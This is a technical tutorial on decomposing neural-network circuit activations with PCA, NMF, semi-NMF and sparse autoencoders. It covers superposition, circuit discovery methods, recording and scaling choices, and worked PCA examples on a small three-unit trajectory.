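# Decomposing Circuit Activations with Non-negative Matrix Factorisation and Principal Component Analysis

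## What a circuit, its activations and a dictionary are

Principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are two standard ways of approximating each row of a large table of numbers as a weighted sum of the same few patterns. PCA dates from the early twentieth century, and NMF became widely known through a 1999 paper by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung. Researchers apply both to tables of an artificial neural network's internal activity, hoping that a few patterns will be easier to understand than thousands of raw numbers. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Many researchers in that field now also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this purpose. An SAE is a small extra network that learns a much larger set of patterns.

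### Units, layers and circuits

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. A unit is any element whose output we can record, such as a neuron, a channel in an image network, or one coordinate of a layer's output. A unit's activation is the number it returns on a given input.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. With r for the residual stream that enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

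r′ = r + Attn(r), and then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′).

The first addition comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions. The second comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies r′ by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector, after the non-linear function, are the activations of the block's neurons. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so its neurons never have negative activations. Many newer models use gated functions whose outputs can be negative, and plain NMF cannot accept negative values.

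Neurons also differ from residual-stream coordinates because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives it a distinct place in the computation. No operation singles out residual-stream coordinates in this way, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the model computes. This difference affects what one can hope to learn from individual neurons and coordinates.

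A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are parts of the network and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit for a whole task is usually expected to be a minimal set of parts that reproduces the model's performance on a dataset of examples. Calling these parts a circuit is a claim because the selection depends on the dataset and the test used to make it.

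### States and trajectories

The activations of all the circuit's units at one moment form a vector called the state. The sequence of states during a run is called the trajectory. What counts as a moment depends on the network.

Take the induction circuit, in which two attention heads of a language model cooperate to continue a repeated pattern. If a passage mentions "Vera Lind" and the name "Vera" turns up again later, the circuit raises the probability that "Lind" comes next. Suppose each head has 64 output coordinates. The state at one token is then a list of 128 numbers, and a 300-token passage gives a trajectory of 300 states, one per token. (One could also hold the token fixed and follow the states from layer to layer.)

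In a recurrent network the moments are time steps. Such a network reads one word at a time and updates a single hidden vector, so the trajectory is the path of that vector. Jeffrey Elman used PCA to look at these paths in 1991, in a simple recurrent network that read sentences. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied PCA to networks that judged whether a text was positive or negative. Two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden vector. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along a line, "horrible" pushed it the other way, and uninformative words hardly moved it. The circuit here is the entire recurrent layer, so the subset includes every unit in it.

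That result is encouraging for anyone who wants a small set of patterns, but the task is very simple. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), recurrent networks that sort text into N categories store a running tally in a shape of N − 1 dimensions, so two categories need a line and three need a triangle. A language model in ordinary use represents much more than a tally.

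### Why single units can be hard to read

Looking at a state's units one at a time often fails to explain the state. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A single concept may also be spread over many units, none of which means much alone.

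*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two concepts and two units to show that a rotation alone can cause both problems. If each concept has its own unit, both units are readable. After a 45-degree rotation, one concept raises both units equally, and the second raises one unit and lowers the other. Each unit now responds to both concepts, and each concept is spread across both units. No information is lost, and rotating the axes back makes the units readable again.

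The superposition hypothesis makes the stronger claim that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each concept has its own direction in activation space, and these directions are almost at right angles. When one concept is present, others therefore appear faintly present too. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time.

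Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two concepts and one unit. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other. The unit's activation is +1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. A ReLU applied to the activation recovers the first concept, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. Both are wrong only when both concepts are present, which has probability p². At p = 0.01, the ReLU readouts capture about 99 per cent of the variance of each concept, while the best linear readout captures half, however rare the concepts are.

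Elhage and colleagues found superposition in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data, but say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, so finding them in a real network does not prove that it uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron that must predict the next token in four equally common, mutually exclusive situations. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in just one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though superposition is impossible in this network. Some neurons are also readable, and some recent work finds MLP neurons more interpretable than this history would suggest.

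### The shared form: X ≈ HD

If units are poor building blocks, one can look for better ones in the data. Stack the recorded states into a matrix X, with one row per state and one column per unit, and approximate it as

X ≈ HD.

Each row of the dictionary D is a vector of the same length as a state and represents a pattern of activity across the units. Row t of H contains the coefficients for moment t, which are the amounts of each pattern in the state at that moment. The vectors in a PCA or NMF dictionary are called components, and the number of components is called the rank.

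The equation alone does not determine H and D uniquely. For any invertible matrix R of the right size, HD = (HR)(R⁻¹D), so every solution has infinitely many alternatives that fit equally well. The methods differ in the constraints they place on H and D. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes PCA, NMF and the SAE as the same minimisation of squared error under different constraints, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) does the same with more methods.

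| Method | Coefficients (H) | Dictionary (D) | Size of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | any sign | orthogonal components, ordered by variance | at most the number of units |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | the researcher sets it, usually low |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | any sign | the researcher sets it |
| SAE | non-negative, few above zero | any sign, vectors of length one | often many times the number of units |

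PCA in its usual centred form subtracts the mean state before the fit and adds it back afterwards. NMF requires non-negative data. Semi-NMF drops that requirement but keeps the coefficients non-negative, so each state is still a sum of parts with none subtracted. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses semi-NMF for MLP neurons because their activations often have both signs.

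Suppose three units pass through the states (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3). Two NMF components, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), rebuild all three states exactly, with coefficients (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). The first component represents units one and two firing together, and the second represents unit three firing. PCA at rank 2 also rebuilds the states exactly, but its first component is roughly (0.47, 0.47, −0.75), a contrast between the pair and the third unit. The states vary most along this direction, but it may not be sensible to call it a part.

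At a given rank, no method of this form has a lower squared error than PCA, but the non-negativity constraint can add little error. In Fel and colleagues' comparison on three image classifiers, NMF's relative error was only 0.02 to 0.03 above PCA's (0.57 against 0.54 on ResNet50). PCA can also reconstruct a unit that sits behind a ReLU with a negative activation, which the network could never produce. Rocchi and colleagues describe all these methods as building states inside a cone, the set of non-negative mixtures of the dictionary's vectors. This description fits NMF, semi-NMF and the SAE, but not PCA, because its coefficients may be negative and its reconstructions fill a flat subspace.

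None of these fits uses the time order of the rows. Shuffling the rows of X does not affect the result, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) notes for positions in an image. To see the trajectory, one has to put the rows of H back in order and plot them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a state x into coefficients, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximate state x̂. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with states written as rows,

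f(x) = ReLU((x − b)W + c)

x̂ = b + f(x)D

The matrices W and D and the offsets b and c are all learned. The vector f(x) is the row of H that belongs to x, and each row of D is a feature. Training minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every active coefficient. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The features must keep length one, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients, lengthen its features to compensate, and escape the penalty with no gain in sparsity. Some later variants replace the penalty with a hard rule, for example that only the k largest coefficients survive.

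The dictionary can be far larger than the number of units. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. With more features than units, many different sets of coefficients would rebuild the same state, and the preference for few active features narrows the choice. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. If a layer of 512 neurons represents thousands of concepts, PCA cannot give each its own vector, because it can return at most 512 components. If a circuit uses only a handful of concepts, the larger dictionary may add little.

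### One circuit's trajectories or a layer's whole range

The researcher chooses which units form the columns of X and which inputs form its rows, so two dictionaries made with the same method can describe different things. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors drawn from a broad body of text. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies NMF to a whole layer of the game-playing program AlphaZero, using 10,000 randomly selected inputs. Fel and colleagues fit a separate dictionary to images of a single class, which is more like fitting a dictionary to one circuit on the inputs that activate it.

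Fitting a dictionary only to examples of the task uses every component for variation within the task. It can also miss features that all the examples share. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may overlook the dog's head in pictures of dogs, since a pattern present in every example adds nothing to the variance. A broader dataset will include pictures without dogs, but a dictionary fitted to it may have few vectors for the behaviour in question. Comparing PCA on one circuit with an SAE trained on a whole layer therefore changes both the method and the data, and either could explain a difference in the results.

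### Describing activity and explaining computation

The factorisation X ≈ HD is fitted only to activations, without using the weights that produced them or the activations' effects on the output. A dictionary can therefore describe a circuit's activity very well without explaining how the circuit computes.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tests this on a machine that engineers fully understand. The researchers simulated an old processor chip as it booted video games, recorded all 3,510 transistors, and reduced the activity during *Space Invaders* to six NMF components. Some components tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them gave little insight into how the chip processes information and would hardly have helped someone without the circuit diagram to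 draw it.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a direction in activation space by strength. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about a concept. Stronger claims are that the model behaves as before when a researcher replaces the state with its reconstruction, or that altering one direction changes the behaviour through the expected route. The strongest is that the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. Every claim above the weakest needs experiments on the running network; a low reconstruction error is not enough.

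### Recorded and live states

A recorded state is one in the data used to fit the dictionary. A live state is one that arises when the unmodified network runs on the inputs it receives in actual use, including its own earlier outputs if it generates text. The fit minimises error only over recorded states, so it does not guarantee low error on live states that vary in other ways. The chip study had a similar limitation because its simulations covered only the booting of three games, and much of what the processor can do never appeared in the activity.

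A dictionary's coefficients don't show when this happens. Suppose the three-unit network from the toy case enters the live state (2, 0, 3), in which units one and two take different values for the first time. The best non-negative fit with the old components has coefficients (1, 3) and rebuilds the state as (1, 1, 3). Those coefficients look ordinary, so detecting the new behaviour requires checking the reconstruction error.

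## Recording the circuit's activations

Before fitting a dictionary, a researcher has to choose a circuit, which units to record, during which runs and at which moments to record them, and how to scale the values. Each choice affects what the researcher can find with the dictionary.

### Locating the circuit

Most methods for finding a circuit compare two inputs that call for different answers. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to" with "Ana". Changing the second "Tom" to "Ana" gives a corrupted input whose correct continuation is "Tom". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence but overwrites the output of one part, such as an attention head, with its output on the corrupted sentence. If the model's preference for "Ana" over "Tom" drops sharply,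 the behaviour depends on that part.

Every patch needs its own run, which is slow in a large model, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Let M be the preference for the right name, x₀ the corrupted input and x₁ the original. A widely used method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives an activation a the score

[a(x₁) − a(x₀)] × (average of ∂M/∂a at points between x₀ and x₁).

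Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that this average weights every gradient equally, even where the activation is not changing. Suppose the activation a stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 3 in the second half, where the gradient is 0.2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation over the same half gives 0 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the activation's actual contribution. Wu and colleagues' method scores connections the second way, and on fresh samples of prompts its circuits agreed with each other at least as well as those of EAP-IG.

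The researcher then averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the top-ranked connections until the selection reproduces enough of the behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure this with a faithfulness score,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else held at its corrupted values, and ∅ is the model with every part held there. A score of 1 means full recovery, and the usual target is at least 0.8.

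These methods often return a list of connections, but X contains only the activations at the ends of those connections. Two circuits that connect the same heads in different ways therefore give X the same columns, and only the values in those columns can differ.

### When one behaviour has several circuits

The procedure above returns one circuit whether or not the model handles all the examples in the same way, so high faithfulness is no evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks in one dataset: addition, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the tasks need different parts of the model. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two still scored 0.92 on addition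 and 0.70 on entity binding, where the circuit found on binding alone scored 0.60. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

The same can happen within what a person would call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. They tested each circuit on 200 prompts from a related variant. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

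These failures do not necessarily mean that the variants use entirely different circuits. A one-way transfer may only mean that the harder variant's circuit contains the easier one's. Even the pairs that failed in both directions had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). For two circuits of equal size, that overlap means each shares about 62 per cent of its connections with the other.

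Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names, and traced those that GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B answered correctly. Their method needs no corrupted input. It splits the matrix that an attention head uses to compare two tokens into paired directions, and calculates how much each earlier part of the model contributed along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending strongly to the token, records those contributions as the cause of the attention, and repeats the process for earlier parts of the model.

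The prompts fell into families with similar circuits, but the families differed by model. They followed the order of the names in GPT-2 small and the wording in Pythia-160M, but followed neither very clearly in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues' distances suggest that the families are loose. Two prompts with the same wording had circuits 0.78 to 0.92 times as far apart as the average pair in Pythia-160M, 0.85 to 0.99 times in GPT-2 small, and 0.94 to 0.99 times in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the ratio for prompts with the same name order was still 0.96 or 0.98.

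Their most useful finding for recording may be that the families were harder to tell apart when they compared circuits only by which heads and MLP blocks took part. The differences were clearest when they also compared which directions carried the information. One head that moves the name to the output appears in both of GPT-2's families, but its combined inputs in the two cases point in partly opposite directions. A researcher recording this head would use the same columns for both families and find different patterns in them.

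Wu and colleagues used a different attribution method and found that circuits depended on the prompt's wording. In GPT-2 small, on the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, the circuits for 1,000 prompts formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap.

Different searches can also find different circuits for the same prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each solves the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that no circuit is *the* mechanism. Another of their results complicates this conclusion, because removing the first circuit leaves nearly all of the second in place, but the remaining network gets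 only 46 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing between two names. A subgraph's performance alone therefore seems a poor guide to what it does among the model's other connections, which is what a recording of the intact model captures.

The circuit also depends on the attribution method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with another attribution method on six tasks and five models. When both searched for heads and MLP blocks, their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes such instability to three steps that these methods share: scoring, which gives results that vary from prompt to prompt even with exact interventions; averaging the scores over limited data; and applying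 a hard threshold to decide what the circuit includes.

Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. They list the connections that matter for each example, compress each list to 20 numbers with PCA, cluster the results, and find one circuit per cluster. PCA here summarises attribution scores, not activations. The clusters separated different tasks completely. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, they largely separated the two variants, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Clustering can therefore catch large differences, but for the other pairs it did not consistently reveal more than random splits did.

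A sensible precaution is to search for the circuit separately in each group of prompts, use every unit found in any group's circuit as a column of X, and label each row with its group. One can then check whether a component varies with the computation or only with the wording of the prompts.

### Which units to record

A circuit is usually given as a list of attention heads and MLP blocks, each containing many units. Researchers can also search for individual neurons directly, which produces very different columns in the activation matrix.

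For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of parts as that example's circuit. They counted a part as belonging to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these circuits. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. However, removing a task's heads and blocks reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's heads and blocks. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

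Whole heads and blocks therefore give stable columns, but much of their activations may reflect general processing that every task needs, and PCA's first components could capture that. Neurons are more specific to the task. But if the researcher keeps only the neurons that most examples share, X will omit nearly all of the neurons that matter for any one example. Including every neuron that matters for some example avoids this but makes X much wider, with many columns active on only a few rows.

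Some evidence supports the neuron option. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons perform as well as circuits made of SAE features at the same sparsity. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), that result is for subject–verb agreement, so it may not hold for tasks that depend less on grammar.

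### Signs at each recording site

The recording site also determines whether plain NMF is an option.

| Recording site | Values | Plain NMF |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | zero or positive | works directly |
| GELU neurons | positive, or slightly below zero | works after clipping |
| Gated MLP neurons | both signs | needs altered data |
| Head outputs and residual stream | both signs | needs altered data |

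PCA, semi-NMF and SAEs accept data from all four sites.

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its lowest value is about −0.17, near z = −0.75. Clipping negative values to zero changes each neuron's activation only slightly, but these changes add up across neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, and if all of them were at −0.1, clipping would remove as much total squared activation as zeroing one neuron at 5.5. One should therefore measure how much clipping removes before relying on it.

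In a gated MLP, each neuron's activation is the product of a weighted sum and a non-linear function of another weighted sum. The first sum can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative too. Clipping negative values to zero would then discard real activity. One could split each unit into two columns, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), but a component can put weight on both halves of the same unit, which then cancel. Adding a constant to every entry also removes the negatives, but it makes inactive units look active.

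Semi-NMF avoids these repairs. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to the neurons of an MLP block, recorded just before the block's second matrix. The paper's data matrix is the transpose of X, with neurons as rows and tokens as columns. Each component is therefore a weighted group of neurons, and multiplying it by the second matrix gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream. Recording the block's output would give only that vector, which many different groups of neurons can produce.

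Residual-stream coordinates pose another problem for NMF because the choice of axes is arbitrary. Rotating the axes leaves the model's computation unchanged but can turn a positive entry negative, so NMF's result would depend on that choice even if all the recorded values were non-negative. PCA's components rotate with the data. The components of basic semi-NMF do too, since it requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, but Shafran and colleagues add a step that zeroes small entries of each component, which makes the result depend on the axes again.

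### Which runs and which moments

Runs should cover the variation that the dictionary is meant to describe. Franco and colleagues used the same number of prompts for every wording and name order, which prevents one common template from dominating. They also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it leaves the dictionary with no examples of failure. More generally, a dictionary fitted to unrepresentative runs may describe live states badly.

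Which token positions to record depends on where the circuit acts. In IOI, the model predicts the answer at the last token, but some heads act earlier, when a name appears for the second time. Recording only the last token gives one state per prompt, which doesn't show how activations change across tokens. Recording every token does show this, but many rows may then come from positions where the circuit is inactive.

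First-token rows need checking before any fit, because Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found up to 99.9 per cent of residual-stream variance along one direction. Leaving out the first token cut that share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A trajectory over layers has one row per layer, so each column must mean the same thing at every layer. Residual-stream coordinates meet this condition, at least nominally, because each layer adds to the same vector. Neuron 40 in one layer has no special relation to neuron 40 in the next, so neuron activations don't meet it. If a circuit's neurons lie in several layers, one can instead concatenate their activations into one long vector per token and use tokens as the rows.

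### Stacking, centring and scaling

The later sections use a small example. Three ReLU neurons form the circuit, and one run of three tokens gives one trajectory:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Unit one falls as unit three rises, and unit two stays constant. The table's entries are the matrix X.

With multiple runs, one stacks their trajectories and records which run and moment each row came from. Both PCA and NMF minimise a squared error summed over rows, so a 300-token run counts 30 times as much as a 10-token run. A few long documents can therefore shape the whole dictionary. To give runs equal weight, one can sample the same number of rows from each, or divide every row by the square root of its run's length before the fit and multiply its coefficients by the same number afterwards. For centred PCA, one computes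 a mean that also weights runs equally and subtracts it before dividing the rows.

**Centring** subtracts each unit's mean. The means in the example are 1, 2 and 1, which leaves the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Unit two's values are now all zero, even though the unit may be essential to the behaviour. Centring also creates negative numbers, which plain NMF can't accept, so NMF must use the uncentred data and account for unit two's steady activity.

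**Unit scaling** divides each column by its standard deviation so that a few units with large variance don't dominate. The division fails for unit two, whose standard deviation is zero. Scaling also inflates the small fluctuations of a unit that barely varies until they count as much as any other unit's activity. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), a primer on PCA for recordings of human brain activity, advises against automatic scaling when differences in amplitude are meaningful.

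In a ReLU network, the amplitude is partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing anything downstream. Multiplying each column by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector removes this ambiguity, because the column then measures how much the neuron contributes to the next layer. Any positive scaling keeps the data non-negative, as NMF requires, but it changes how much each neuron's errors count in the fit, so it can change the components.

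**Averaging over runs** replaces many trajectories with their mean at each moment, which suppresses whatever is peculiar to single runs. The runs must share corresponding moments, such as the second mention of a name in every prompt. Averaging can also erase the behaviour. Suppose a second run passes through the example's states in reverse, from (0, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 0). The average is (1, 2, 1) at all three moments, so the circuit's activations appear constant even though they changed in both runs. Averaging over prompts that use different circuits carries the same risk, so one should average only within groups of prompts that use the same circuit, if at all.

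The groups should still share one dictionary. Hadid and colleagues point out that fitting PCA separately to each condition gives each one its own axes, and that comparing trajectories requires a common set.

### Why the fits ignore temporal order

Write xₜ for row t of X and hₜ for row t of H. The squared error is

‖X − HD‖² = Σₜ ‖xₜ − hₜD‖².

Each term involves a single moment, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Shuffling the coefficients in the same way gives

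‖PX − (PH)D‖² = ‖P(X − HD)‖² = ‖X − HD‖²,

because moving rows around does not alter the sum of their squares. The shuffled coefficients are non-negative whenever the original ones are, so NMF's constraint still holds, and the mean that centred PCA subtracts is the same in any order. Every dictionary therefore fits the shuffled data exactly as well as the original. In practice an NMF program may still return a different dictionary after a shuffle, because it starts from random values and can settle on a different solution.

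Running the example backwards, so that activity passes from unit three to unit one, would therefore leave the set of best dictionaries unchanged. A researcher who wants the dictionary to contain short sequences can join each state to the next, so that each row becomes (xₜ, xₜ₊₁). The example then has two rows of six numbers, (2, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 2), and running it backwards produces different rows. Joining the states doubles the number of columns and removes one row per run.

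## Decomposing trajectories with principal component analysis

At any rank k, as noted earlier, PCA has the lowest possible squared error on the recorded states. Linear algebra gives this solution exactly.

### The best approximation of rank k

Let μ be the mean state and Y the centred data, so that row t of Y is xₜ − μ. PCA approximates Y by HD.

We can take the k rows of D to have length one and to lie at right angles to each other, because H can absorb whatever change puts them in that form. For a given D, the best coefficients are the projections of the states onto the components, H = YDᵀ. The error is then at right angles to everything D captures, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

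‖Y − HD‖² = ‖Y‖² − ‖YDᵀ‖².

Since ‖Y‖² does not depend on D, minimising the error means maximising ‖YDᵀ‖². For a single component d, this quantity is dYᵀYdᵀ. Dividing YᵀY by the number of states gives the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of units varies together.

The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of YᵀY are directions at right angles to each other that the matrix stretches without turning. The amounts of stretching are the eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If d contains an amount wᵢ of each vᵢ, then

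dYᵀYdᵀ = λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + …

The squared amounts add up to 1 because d has length one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. This average is largest when all the weight is on λ₁, so v₁ is the best single component. With k components at right angles, the squared amounts of any one eigenvector add up to at most 1 across the components. The best dictionary is therefore the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Raising the rank by one adds a component and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

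In practice, most programs use the singular value decomposition, which writes the centred data as

Y = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are at right angles to each other and have length one, as are the columns of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Substituting Y = UΣVᵀ into YᵀY gives VΣ²Vᵀ, so the columns of V are the components and λᵢ = σᵢ². The coefficients of component i are column i of U multiplied by σᵢ.

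The same substitution gives YYᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. The matrix YYᵀ contains the dot products between centred states and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as YᵀY. For a circuit with 10,000 units and a run of 300 tokens, it has 300 rows instead of the 10,000 in YᵀY. The factorisation also shows that the curve a coefficient follows over a run depends only on these dot products, which will matter for random walks.

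### Explained variance, signs and near-ties

The share of variance that component i explains is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The unexplained fraction is one minus the total share of the chosen components. It helps in choosing the rank, which a later section covers.

Hadid and colleagues point out that the sign of a component is arbitrary. Multiplying a component and its coefficients by −1 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but turns a rising curve into a falling one. Plots of coefficients should therefore include the component's weights, and signs should be aligned before comparing two fits.

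A more serious ambiguity arises when two eigenvalues are equal. Any pair of directions at right angles in the plane of the two eigenvectors then explains the same variance, so PCA has no reason to prefer one pair. If the eigenvalues are merely close, PCA does return a definite pair, but a little noise can turn it a long way. Suppose fresh data add a term ε linking two components with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. The new components are the old ones turned by an angle θ, where

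tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂).

With eigenvalues of 10 and 5, ε = 0.1 turns the components by about 1 degree. The same ε turns them by 32 degrees when the eigenvalues are 10 and 9.9. The plane containing them can still be stable if the third eigenvalue is well below the first two. In that case, a researcher should interpret the plane as a whole rather than name its two axes separately.

### The example with and without centring

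The three-token run has the states (2, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2). Once centred on their mean, (1, 2, 1), they lie on one line through the origin, so a single component, (1, 0, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4, explains all the variance.

Without centring, the calculation uses XᵀX:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

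Multiplying this matrix by (1, 2, 1) gives (18, 36, 18), so (1, 2, 1)/√6 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 18. The other component is (1, 0, −1)/√2, again with eigenvalue 4, and the last eigenvalue is zero. The coefficients are:

| Moment | (1, 2, 1)/√6, uncentred only | (1, 0, −1)/√2, both fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.45 | −1.41 |

The centred fit describes a single change, in which activity moves from unit one to unit three. Unit two has a weight of zero, and its steady activity appears only in the mean. The uncentred fit includes that activity in a separate component, which accounts for 18/22, or 82 per cent, of the total squared activation but stays constant throughout the run. It would be a mistake to call this component the circuit's main process if the question is what happens from token to token.

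The two fits agree this neatly only because the mean state happens to be perpendicular to the direction of change. If unit one were higher by 1 at every moment, the mean would be (2, 2, 1), and the first uncentred coefficient would fall from about 3.4 to 2.6 over the run. The component would then mix steady activity with change. Centring is usually better for studying a trajectory, as long as the researcher also looks at the mean.

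Neither fit establishes how many processes are at work. The activity may be one process passing from unit one to unit three, or one process fading while an unrelated one grows. In *Sparse component analysis*, Musacchio (2026) explains that PCA can combine processes active at different times because it selects axes by how much variance they capture, not by how well they separate the processes.

PCA also uses only the mean and the covariances. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows that a single Gaussian cloud of points, a set of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. Plotting the states themselves, as well as the components, would distinguish them.

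### Trajectories in trained networks

A plot of coefficients in time order can show where runs start, when they separate and where they end. In the simple case of the recurrent sentiment networks described earlier, the state moved along a line as evidence accumulated. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* studies networks that sort requests into several intents, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. It finds that as these networks read a sentence, the hidden state moves from the initial state to one of several separate outer regions, one for each intent.

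The network scores each intent by taking the dot product of the final state with that intent's row of output weights and adding a constant. The outer regions lie in the directions of these rows, so where a trajectory ends is clearly related to the network's answer. On a second dataset, in which some intents are rare, the rare intents form less distinct clusters. The study therefore measures the clusters' separation and their alignment with the output weights separately, because a cluster can be far from the others but misaligned with the output weights.

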